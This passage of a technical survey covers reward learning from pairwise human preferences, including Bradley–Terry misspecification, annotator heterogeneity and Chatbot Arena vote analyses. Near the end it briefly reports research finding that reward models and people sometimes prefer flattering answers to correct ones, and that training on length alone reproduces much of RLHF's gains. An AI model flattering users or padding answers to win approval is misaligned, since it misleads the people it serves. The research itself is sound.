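The plug-in intervals fail because they account for how predictions vary between prompts but not for the error in μ̂. More data makes the intervals narrower without fixing this. On 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous pairs of chatbots, the plug-in intervals for 20 models had almost no width. All three scores broadly agreed with an earlier published ranking, though the Bradley–Terry projection differed from it most.

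Only the Borda score has full double robustness, because it is linear in the probabilities. The other two scores are nonlinear in them, so an error proportional to the square of the error in μ̂ remains. For those scores, μ̂ must converge faster than n^(−1/4) even if we know exactly how the leaderboard selected the pairs. All three scores also require that, given the prompt, whether a pair was judged doesn't depend on what the judgement would have been.

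### Confidence intervals for a learned reward

For a reward that is linear in known features, one can attach an interval to a single response. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this while allowing annotators to differ in reliability. In their model, an annotator with characteristics x prefers a to b with probability

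σ(m(x)·[θᵀφ(s,a) − θᵀφ(s,b)]), where m(x) = ψ₀(x) + γᵀψ(x).

All annotators share the reward θᵀφ. The multiplier m(x) depends on an annotator's traits, such as age and familiarity with language models. An annotator with a large multiplier nearly always picks the better response, one with a multiplier of zero picks at random, and one with a negative multiplier tends to pick the worse response. The coefficient of ψ₀ is fixed at 1 because otherwise one could double every multiplier and halve every reward without changing the choice probabilities.

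The loss is convex in θ for fixed γ and in γ for fixed θ, but not in both together, so the algorithm alternates gradient steps between them. If it starts close enough to the true parameters and runs for enough steps, then as n grows

√n·(θ̂ᵀφ(s,a) − θᵀφ(s,a)) approaches a normal distribution with variance φ(s,a)ᵀ·Ĩ⁻¹·φ(s,a).

The matrix Ĩ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood responds to each parameter:

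Ĩ = I_θθ − I_θγ·I_γγ⁻¹·I_γθ.

The first term is the information about θ if the annotators' reliability were known. The second removes the part that a change in γ could also explain. The theorem requires Ĩ to be positive definite, so that some information about the reward remains in every direction. Suppose there is one reward weight and one reliability weight. If the correlation between them in the information matrix is 0.9, the interval is 2.3 times as wide as it would be with known reliability. If the correlation is zero, estimating reliability does not widen the interval.

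The feature differences between compared responses must also vary in every direction. This condition rules out features that depend only on the prompt, and it makes an interval for a single response's absolute reward meaningful. With S as the estimate of Ĩ⁻¹, the 95% interval is θ̂ᵀφ ± 1.96·√(φᵀSφ/n).

In a bandit, replacing φ with x_π gives an interval for a policy's value relative to a baseline, where x_π is the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the baseline. The interval is valid only if the policy is fixed in advance.

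Liu and colleagues checked the intervals in simulations with three reward weights, two reliability weights and annotators who followed the model. Over 2,000 trials, nominal 95% intervals for four rewards contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time at n = 200 and about 95% of the time at n = 600.

They then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using 80% of them for training. The reward had 2,048 weights, or about 17 training comparisons per weight, while the theorem assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as n grows. People somewhat familiar with language models had a multiplier 0.203 above the baseline group, with an interval from 0.196 to 0.210. Such narrow intervals are hard to believe, because the formula treats the pairs as independent even though each annotator contributed about 28 comparisons on average and the researchers made the pairs by converting scores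 for several responses to the same prompt.

The next test compared two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. A model won a prompt only if the interval for the difference in reward excluded zero; otherwise the prompt was a tie. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, counting each tie as half a win, so it won only six more prompts than it lost. In one tie, the estimated rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18.

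These intervals add the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that the answers came from different language models. But both rewards use the same θ̂, so their errors are related. The correct variance is

(φ_a − φ_b)ᵀ·S·(φ_a − φ_b)/n.

The correct interval is about a third as wide if the two errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, which could happen when two answers to the same prompt have similar features. Some of the recorded ties may therefore have been detectable differences.

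Liu and colleagues also used the intervals to choose among 20 to 128 sampled answers, picking the one with the highest lower limit instead of the highest estimate. A separate reward model scored these choices 0.7% to 2.2% higher. Across four versions of the selection rule and five sample sizes, the answer picked by lower limit scored higher in 17 of 20 cases, but Liu and colleagues give no standard errors for these differences.

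## What the estimate converges to when the preference model is wrong

Most of the guarantees so far assume that people choose according to Bradley–Terry or some other known formula. If they don't, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges and its error bars still shrink as comparisons accumulate, but the limit can rank responses differently from the people who supplied the data.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

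Suppose people choose one response of a pair with probability p, and a fitted reward predicts q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

measures the mismatch and is zero only if q = p. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that maximum likelihood converges to the reward with the lowest average divergence in the fitted family. Each pair counts in proportion to how often people compared it. As noted for neural-network rewards, the expected loss is this average divergence plus a constant.

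If some reward in the family reproduces the true probabilities, the average divergence can reach zero. Otherwise, the limit cannot match the true probabilities for every pair, and the comparison frequencies determine which pairs it fits well.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this by distorting a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities in a way that left the closest Bradley–Terry model unchanged. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted reward, relative to that closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 without the distortion. Pessimism doesn't help here, because its confidence set shrinks around the same limit.

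### A cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. No reward can reproduce this, since A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. The fit depends entirely on how often people compare each pair:

| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, C–A | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.98 | 0 | −0.98 |
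| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0 | −0.98 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the fitted model gives A an 88% chance of beating C, although people choose C over A 90% of the time. Rotating the shares rotates the ranking, so any of the three responses can rank first.

At the maximum-likelihood estimate, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, A wins 41.5 of every 100 comparisons, 40.5 against B and 1 against C. The fitted model also predicts 41.5 wins for A, but with about 33 against B and 9 against C.

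Such shares arise without anyone choosing them if a language model generates B 69% of the time and A and C 15% each, and people compare pairs of independent samples whenever the two differ.

### When Bradley–Terry holds

Pukdee and colleagues show that choices fit Bradley–Terry if and only if there is a positive function h such that the odds of a beating b are h(a) to h(b) for every pair that people compare. The reward is then ln h. The odds around any loop of comparisons must therefore multiply to 1, but in the cycle above they multiply to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

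They also note that drawing the winner and the loser independently always produces data that satisfies the condition. Suppose a developer treats every response from a strong model as the winner and every response from a weak model as the loser. The strong model produces response a 60% of the time and response b 40%, while the weak model produces a 20% of the time and b 80%. Then a beats b in 48% of the records and b beats a in 8%, which gives odds of 6 to 1. In general, the reward that fits such data is the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's.

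This independence is sufficient but not necessary. If people only ever compare the same two responses, the winner determines the loser, so the two are completely dependent, yet Bradley–Terry can fit any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1. Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing for independence to detect misspecification, but this test can reject data that fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. Multiplying the odds around loops of comparisons is a more reliable check.

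### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues also study how quickly a fitted reward comes to rank responses correctly when its target is in the fitted family. They find that this depends on two quantities. The margin of a pair is the gap between the two target rewards. The connectivity of a dataset is the smallest value that the following ratio takes for any two candidate rewards f and g:

The ratio is the mean squared difference between f's and g's gaps on the compared pairs, divided by the variance of f − g over the test responses to a prompt.

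Connectivity is low when two candidate rewards can nearly agree on every compared pair but disagree about the responses developers will use the reward on. For separate items, connectivity measures how well connected the comparison graph is.

The argument used earlier for fitted advantages applies here too: for any k > 0, the share of correctly ranked pairs is at least

(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (mean squared error in the gaps)/k².

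The mean squared error is at most a constant times a measure of the family's complexity divided by the connectivity.

To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear rewards on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and measured their accuracy on UltraFeedback. Training on SHP, which is built from Reddit votes, gave 78.4%. Two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had larger margins but much lower connectivity, and gave 74.0% and 74.8%. UltraFeedback's own training data gave 82.2%. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity, and the test labels came from another reward model.

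Good connectivity does not correct a wrong choice model. Comparing all three pairs in the cycle equally often is the best-connected design, but it still makes the three estimated rewards equal.

### People who disagree

Choices can also depart from Bradley–Terry because the data pool people who want different things. Suppose 70% of people favour A by 3 units of utility and 30% favour B by 10, and each person follows Bradley–Terry. A wins

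0.7·σ(3) + 0.3·σ(−10) = 67%

of comparisons, so the fitted reward favours A by 0.69. But average utility favours B by 0.9, since 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9. The fit misses this because the sigmoid is almost flat at large gaps. Whether the minority favours B by 4 or by 10 changes its members' choices by less than two percentage points.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Training on its users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few users who need them.

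Maximum likelihood provably ranks responses by Borda count, the same average win rate as the Borda score for language models, if people compare all pairs equally often and every response can have its own reward. Under these assumptions, maximum likelihood matches each response's predicted average win rate to its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the response's reward, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward. In the cycle, every response has an average win rate of 50%, so equal shares give equal rewards.

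*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the theorem to responses drawn with unequal probabilities and shows that it also applies to DPO. A response's score is then its average win rate against responses drawn from the dataset. In the paper's example, half the people assign rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other half assign 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. But if the third response's share of the dataset rises from 2% to 4%, with the rest split equally between the other two, DPO switches from favouring the second response to favouring the first, even with unlimited data.

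Calling B the better response in the two-group example assumes that utilities are comparable across people. A person's choices reveal the utility gap between two responses only in units of that person's inconsistency. The 30% who prefer B may care intensely about it, or they may care moderately and answer very consistently. If one of their units is worth less than 0.7 of a unit for the majority, A has the higher average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make the assumption explicit in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by putting everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and giving everyone the same sensitivity to differences in utility.

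Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging on other grounds. Each person's choices determine their rewards only up to an additive constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum ranks responses the same way whatever those constants are. This rules out, for example, maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. They see no good reason to weight people unequally in general, but equal weighting still assumes that different people's rewards are in comparable units.

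People may also judge by different criteria because researchers asked them to. In HH-RLHF, some labellers picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, one trained on the helpfulness data 52.4%, and one trained on both 25.1%.

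They then fitted a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single number. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution reduced the rate to 13.4% for their best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. To estimate the spread of scores, the method assumes that the scores of two responses vary independently, which need not be true if both depend on who is judging.

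### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

A better algorithm could not recover average utility from the same data. If 70% of people favoured A by 2.84 and 30% favoured B by 4, A would again win 66.7% of comparisons, but average utility would favour A by 0.8. Anonymous choices between A and B look identical in the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, for any deterministic algorithm, there is a population for which unlimited comparisons of every pair produce a ranking different from the one by average utility.

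Gölz and colleagues calculate how much utility this can cost. In their model, a person chooses x over y with probability σ(ω(u(x) − u(y))), where ω is the common sensitivity. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee that the best average utility is less than

(ω/2)·(1 + e^(−ω))/(1 − e^(−ω))

times what the method achieves. At ω = 10 this factor is about 5.

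The proof uses a small minority who get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from the others, while everyone else slightly prefers any of the others to it. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that each response in a pair is preferred half the time. The data therefore don't show which response has the highest average utility, even though its average is about five times that of any other.

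Always choosing the response with the highest Borda count loses at most the square of this factor, about 25 at ω = 10. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, matches the lower bound exactly. In the cycle, it gives each response a third of the time, regardless of how often people compared each pair.

Identifying the groups is also difficult. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with showing that binary choices can fail to distinguish subpopulations, so learning about them requires richer feedback, such as judgements among three options. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, likewise report that identifying the groups requires rankings of at least three responses.

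With three responses and two groups, anonymous pairwise choices provide too little information to identify each group's rewards. There are five unknowns (two reward gaps per group and the size of one group), but pairwise choices supply only three probabilities. Rankings of all three responses supply five. With five responses, there are ten pairs and nine unknowns, so counting alone no longer rules out identification. The negative results mean that no method works for every population, but some populations may still be identifiable.

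In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) examine what an even split between two responses can mean. Everyone may be choosing at random, half the people may firmly prefer each response, or everyone may want to answer "neither" but lack that option. Anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

Asking the same people twice separates lasting disagreement between people from noise in each person's answers. In the two-group example, two different people would disagree 44% of the time, but one person asked twice would give different answers only 6% of the time. If everyone had the same 67% chance of choosing A, both figures would be 44%. The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their preferences, so people who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. Allowing people to abstain shows how many have no preference.

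### Limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who agree on what is good but don't always notice it. A subtle factual error may matter a great deal and still have little effect on choices. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a beats b are

η + m·(r(a) − r(b)),

where r is the reward people would assign after careful thought. The multiplier m ≥ 0 measures how much of the difference they notice, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the response on the left. Both can vary between pairs.

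If m is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, Bradley–Terry holds with a rescaled reward. If m varies, the log-odds around a loop usually don't sum to zero, which is equivalent to violating the condition on multiplied odds. Xing tests whether any reward fits by checking whether these sums are zero. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the test detected a small cyclic component beyond sampling noise, though pooling different voters and prompts could also have produced it.

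Passing the test doesn't show that the fitted reward is correct. If people favour a confident tone by the same amount in every comparison, the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, and the fitted reward includes a bonus for that tone.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better option in every pair. Suppose the true order is A, B, C. A wins 60% of comparisons with B and 60% with C, while B wins 88% against C because C's flaws are obvious next to B. If all pairs are sampled equally, B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so the fitted reward ranks B first.

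More comparisons of the same kind cannot separate attention from reward. A 60% win rate could come from a reward gap of 0.4 that people notice fully, or from a gap of 4 if they notice only a tenth of it. If defaults can take any value, every reward fits the data.

Labellers' attention also affects how much data a ranking needs, even when m is known. When the true gap is 1, finding the better response with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 comparisons at m = 1 and at least 324 at m = 0.1. Giving labellers more time or better tools could therefore help more than collecting many more quick judgements.

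### An unknown link function

Even if one reward governs everyone's choices, the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities may not be the sigmoid. Suppose people follow Bradley–Terry 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. For a single pair, a Bradley–Terry fit then estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.89 and a true gap of 6 as 2.9.

If the link is unknown but strictly increasing, a higher choice probability still means a larger reward gap. Comparisons therefore rank the gaps, and with enough closely spaced responses this ranking determines the reward up to its zero point and unit. The missing unit matters in RLHF because the effect of a KL penalty of a given strength depends on it.

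Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating the reward at all. They assume only that the link is smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Ask judges to compare N pairs of batches, each with D trajectories from the old policy in one batch and D from the changed policy in the other.
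3. Move the parameters in that direction if the changed policy wins the majority, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

Batches are necessary because the better policy can lose most comparisons of single trajectories. Suppose one policy always earns 1, and another earns 10 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise. The second has twice the value, but under Bradley–Terry it loses 58% of single comparisons. Averaging over a large batch removes the problem if judges can assess the average quality of many trajectories at once.

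Zhang and Ying bound the average size of the value's gradient at the policy the algorithm returns. For d parameters, T rounds and a link with slope s at zero, the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

√d·(√(H/T) + 1/(√s·N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

where ε_D is the smallest difference in value that batches of size D can reliably reveal. It is at most of order H/√D. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy hardly improve it, not that the policy is the best one. The algorithm also needs new comparisons in every round, so the theorem gives no guarantee for offline data.

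In two simulated robot tasks, Zhang and Ying replaced a logistic link with a linear one. Their method's average return fell by about 50 in each task, to 1,542 and 3,006. The average return of a similar method that assumes a logistic link fell by 388 and 248, to 1,346 and 2,831. These tests used single trajectories and one comparison per round, while the theorem uses large batches.

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns offline comparisons into linear constraints on the reward without assuming a choice model. The paper proves a guarantee for how well the learned reward generalizes to new pairs of trajectories. When people sometimes prefer one trajectory and sometimes the other, strict constraints would force the two returns to be equal, so noisy data require some slack.

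### When the right order is enough

When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, whether the learned reward still ranks responses correctly depends on the people giving the preferences and on how the comparisons are sampled. A common defence of Bradley–Terry is that a reward model only has to get this ranking right.

If all choices depend on one reward through some increasing link function, a response with a higher reward also has a higher average win rate. By the Borda theorem, the fitted rewards then rank the responses correctly when people compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each response its own reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the same for people who disagree, if their deviations from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition, because opinions about the grants vary far more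 than opinions about other advice.

Uneven sampling can reverse the order even with a single true reward. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time, and the true rewards of A, B, D and C are 3, 2.8, 1.4 and 0. If people compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C, the fitted reward is 2.28 higher for A than for C, and 2.44 higher for B than for C. B's lead over C is the sum of two smaller gaps, and random answers shrink smaller gaps less. The fit therefore ranks B above A, and collecting more of these comparisons does not correct the error.

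A reward estimate that ranks responses correctly is enough for a policy that can freely choose the best response to each prompt. The sizes of the differences between rewards also matter when an algorithm adds rewards over several steps, weighs risky outcomes or trades reward against a KL penalty. The ranking below the top response may matter too, if the policy has to stay close to a reference model that rarely produces that response.

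Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in this last case can grow exponentially with ω. Their construction works as follows at ω = 10:

| Response | Utility for 99.98% of people | Utility for 0.02% of people | Average utility | Chance of beating c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.022% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

The fit correctly ranks *c* first. But if *c* appears in the data more than about 21,000 times as often as *a* or *b*, nearly all comparisons involving *a* or *b* are against *c*, and the fit gives *b* a higher reward than *a*. If a policy has to stay close to a reference model that almost never produces *c*, it must choose between *a* and *b*. It picks *b* and gets about 1/500 of the average utility it would have gotten from *a*.

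The example relies on a large mismatch between the compared responses and the reference model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the compared responses come from the reference model itself.

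## How real preference data compare with the assumptions

Chatbot Arena's public votes provide the largest tests of the choice model. The leaderboard gives each language model one Bradley–Terry score. If one score per model is enough to describe the votes, the log-odds that one model beats another must equal the sum of the log-odds along any chain of models connecting them.

### Does one score per model fit the votes?

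Xing tested whether one score per model could explain 15,001 votes between 32 models, leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone produces some cyclic variation, but votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. The misfit is small. After a correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per vote, equivalent to an error of about two percentage points in the choice probability of a closely matched pair. The evidence of misfit weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides.

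In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) identified one source of misfit using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They multiplied the score gap between two models by a factor that depends on how the models are related and is fixed at 1 for unrelated models. They then repeated the analysis with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models.

| Relation between the models | Factor, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Factor, 2025 votes |
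|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

For example, the larger Llama 3 model beats the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues argue that this happens because near-copies share most of their traits, so the few details that differ decide the vote. Xing attributes cycles to limited attention, which would instead bring votes closer to even when two models are hard to tell apart. Related models also tie more often, and the factor for versions of one model falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes ties.

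Reward models often train on pairs of responses from the same language model, which are even more closely related. Bakshi and colleagues caution that Arena scores a model across many prompts, so their result doesn't show that the same distortion affects responses to a single prompt. If the distortion does occur there, a dataset mixing near-copies with unrelated responses would make a reward gap of 0.5 between near-copies look like 0.69.

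For unrelated models, the log-odds from direct votes rise by 0.99 for each unit that the chains predict, very close to the 1 that Bradley–Terry requires. But this is weak evidence for the sigmoid, because Arena's models are mostly too close in quality for the votes to distinguish it from similar link functions. For example, suppose people answer at random 10% of the time and follow Bradley–Terry otherwise. Two gaps of 0.5 would then predict a combined gap only 1% larger than the one measured directly, and two gaps of 1 would predict one 5% larger. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids the problem by proving convergence guarantees for policies learned without a known link.

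Pairwise votes can't test Plackett–Luce's assumption that the odds between two responses don't depend on the rest of the list. Bakshi and colleagues gave language-model judges three answers at a time and found that a near-copy of an answer drew votes mostly from that answer. The shift in log-odds was 0.10 with all prompts pooled. Within single prompts it was smaller, and clear for only two of the four judges.

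### How often do people repeat their own choices?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal memories and the other didn't. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change, so a forced choice might have produced more agreement. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from 57% to 78%.

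The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent answers, but inconsistency limits how accurately any reward model can predict choices. If a person picks one response with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs are equally difficult, agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, so the best possible accuracy is 80%. If instead 36% of pairs have a certain winner and the rest are 50–50, agreement is still 68%, but so is the best possible accuracy.

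The same calculation applies to agreement between people. InstructGPT's developers reported that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which puts the limit on accuracy between 73% and 84%. Their reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers who had supplied training data and 69.6% of choices by other labellers. An accuracy near 70% can therefore be close to the limit.

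Inconsistency is more harmful when it depends on irrelevant details. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether people rated near-identical items consistently on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 17% of 281 pairs of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

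These data are ratings, so they don't directly measure the noise in choices. Someone with no opinion about two greetings would choose at random, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent that with equal rewards. Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem, because it can end up in the fitted reward as if it were a preference.

### Do people share one reward?

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the result towards permissiveness. The scale could explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency,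 so developers would struggle to screen for it in advance.

People can share a reward and still differ in how reliably they follow it. In an analysis of PRISM, Liu and colleagues estimated that the multiplier on the reward gap was 0.28 higher for annotators aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group. Xing found larger differences in an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a question with a known right answer. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds varied by a factor of six between participants. Judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, but the result shows that a shared link function can be very inaccurate even when people's values don't differ.

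A single reward can still predict the choices of new people fairly well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted one set of weights on about 12 features, such as response quality and unwarranted personal assumptions. The test used only the 291 comparisons with a strong preference, all from people who had contributed no training data, and the model predicted 72.8% of them correctly. Participants repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time, so the shared reward predicted choices about as well as a person's own earlier answer would have. This comparison is rough because the repeat rate is based on only 46 strong preferences from ten people.

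### How do pairs and labels enter the data?

The theorem for linear rewards allows any choice of pairs that the votes did not influence. Developers can therefore filter pairs by their prompts and responses without invalidating the theorem, although filtering changes what the data cover. In the memory study, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to memory.

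Filtering votes by strength of preference can change the estimated reward gap. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b. Half of them call a "much better", while only a quarter of those who prefer b call b "much better". If a developer keeps only strong preferences, a wins 75% of the remaining votes, and the estimated reward gap rises from 0.41 to 1.10. The memory study trained its reward model only on strong preferences for consistency, so the model's scores reflect those preferences rather than all choices.

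Arena chooses which models to compare partly based on earlier votes. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the likelihood remains valid because the selection depends only on votes already in the data, but the theorem for linear rewards doesn't cover such data. In the 2023–24 data, the variance of the votes was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce under the fitted model. In the 2025 data, it was 1.13 times. Standard errors that ignore this excess would be too small by factors of 1.31 and 1.06. Some of the excess could come from the choice model fitting poorly rather than from dependence between votes.

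Large datasets often contain inferred preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to 300,000 questions. At most about 53,000 came from people who compared two answers directly. The rest, over 95%, came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred if it appeared later than another and still has a higher score. The voters may never have compared those two answers, and one answer can appear in several pairs, so the dataset contains less independent evidence than 1.3 million separate judgments would provide.

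AI systems also supply many labels. Jahan and colleagues found that language-model judges violated transitivity in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 when judging overall quality. Such rates don't refute Bradley–Terry if the judge's answers are random. For example, if three responses have rewards spaced 1 apart, independent Bradley–Terry choices between each pair form a cycle 12.7% of the time.

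*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test, comparing violations with those that noise around a single ordering could produce. Every combination of model and dataset showed significantly more large violations than this (p < 0.01). In one set of moral dilemmas, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

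Even a perfectly transitive AI judge could have the wrong preferences. In the memory study, a language-model judge matched users' strong preferences only 59.6% of the time and was far more likely than users to favour answers that used memories. More labels from that judge would bring the fitted reward closer to the judge's preferences rather than the users'.

### Length, wording and flattery

Jahan and colleagues also used a balanced sample of about 5,000 comparisons to examine which qualities of an answer predict people's choices. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights in a logistic regression, and factuality had a moderate one. Automatic tools scored the answers, so errors in measuring factuality could have made people seem less concerned about it than they are.

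Surface features matter in Arena's votes too. In the 2025 data, a one-standard-deviation increase in the similarity of two models' wording made votes between them 12% more decisive on the log-odds scale. The figures were 9% for formatting and 7% for meaning. They don't measure which style people prefer.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran RLHF with a reward based only on response length. This reproduced most of the improvement of ordinary RLHF over the starting model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

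If people consistently favor longer or more flattering answers, the fitted reward will favor them too, as with the confident tone described earlier. This counts as success under the theorems because they define the true reward by people's choices.

### Do the data cover the trained policy?

Public datasets mostly contain responses from models other than the one a developer wants to train. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained their PRISM reward on answers from models such as Flan-T5 and GPT-4, but used it to score answers from Zephyr, Dolly and a version of Mistral.

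Coverage measured by probability ratios can't give a useful guarantee in such cases. Suppose the log-probabilities that two models give to a response differ by an average of only 0.1 per token. Over a 300-token response, the KL divergence is 30, so the coefficient C^π is at least e³⁰, or about 10¹³. Any useful guarantee has to rely instead on the two models' responses having similar features.

Similar features may not be enough if they are too coarse. Under the same instructions, participants in the memory study preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories to those without by 48.1% to 36.5%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the answers without memories by 59.5% to 30.7%. If a reward's only feature were whether an answer used memories, the fitted weight on that feature would be positive for Claude Opus 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The features would have to describe how well each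 answer used the memories.

Existing reward models also transferred poorly to this task. The pretrained Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models averaged 58.8% accuracy on the strong preferences, close to what always guessing the more common choice would achieve.

### Realistic numbers in the linear bound

The bound for linear rewards can be solved for the number of comparisons that guarantees an error of at most ε in the reward gap:

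n = (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²ε²),

with the unknown constant C set to 1. With the 4,096 features that Liu and colleagues give for LLaMA 7B, LB = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 37 million comparisons. An error of 0.1 would change a predicted choice probability of 50% to 52.5%.

The table gives the bound for datasets of various sizes, on the generous assumption that all their comparisons are independent and follow Bradley–Terry.

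| Comparisons | Bound at LB = 1 | Bound at LB = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 42,306 (PRISM pairs) | 3.0 | 6,900 |
| 135,634 (Arena, 2025) | 1.7 | 3,800 |
| 1.3 million (LFQA-HP-1M) | 0.53 | 1,200 |
| 37 million | 0.10 | 230 |

Giving every response the same reward would produce an error of at most 2 at LB = 1 and at most 10 at LB = 5, so a bound above those values is uninformative. At LB = 5, it would take about 20 billion comparisons to bring the bound below 10 and about 200 trillion to bring it down to 0.1.

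These numbers show how little the theorem can guarantee, not how badly reward models perform, because the proof assumes the worst case for every comparison. If all choices had a probability of 80%, the standard large-sample formula would give a mean squared error of

d/(0.16·n).

An error of 0.1 would then take about 2.6 million comparisons, and an error of 1 would take 26,000. The formula underestimates the number needed in the second case, because it assumes that comparisons far outnumber features.

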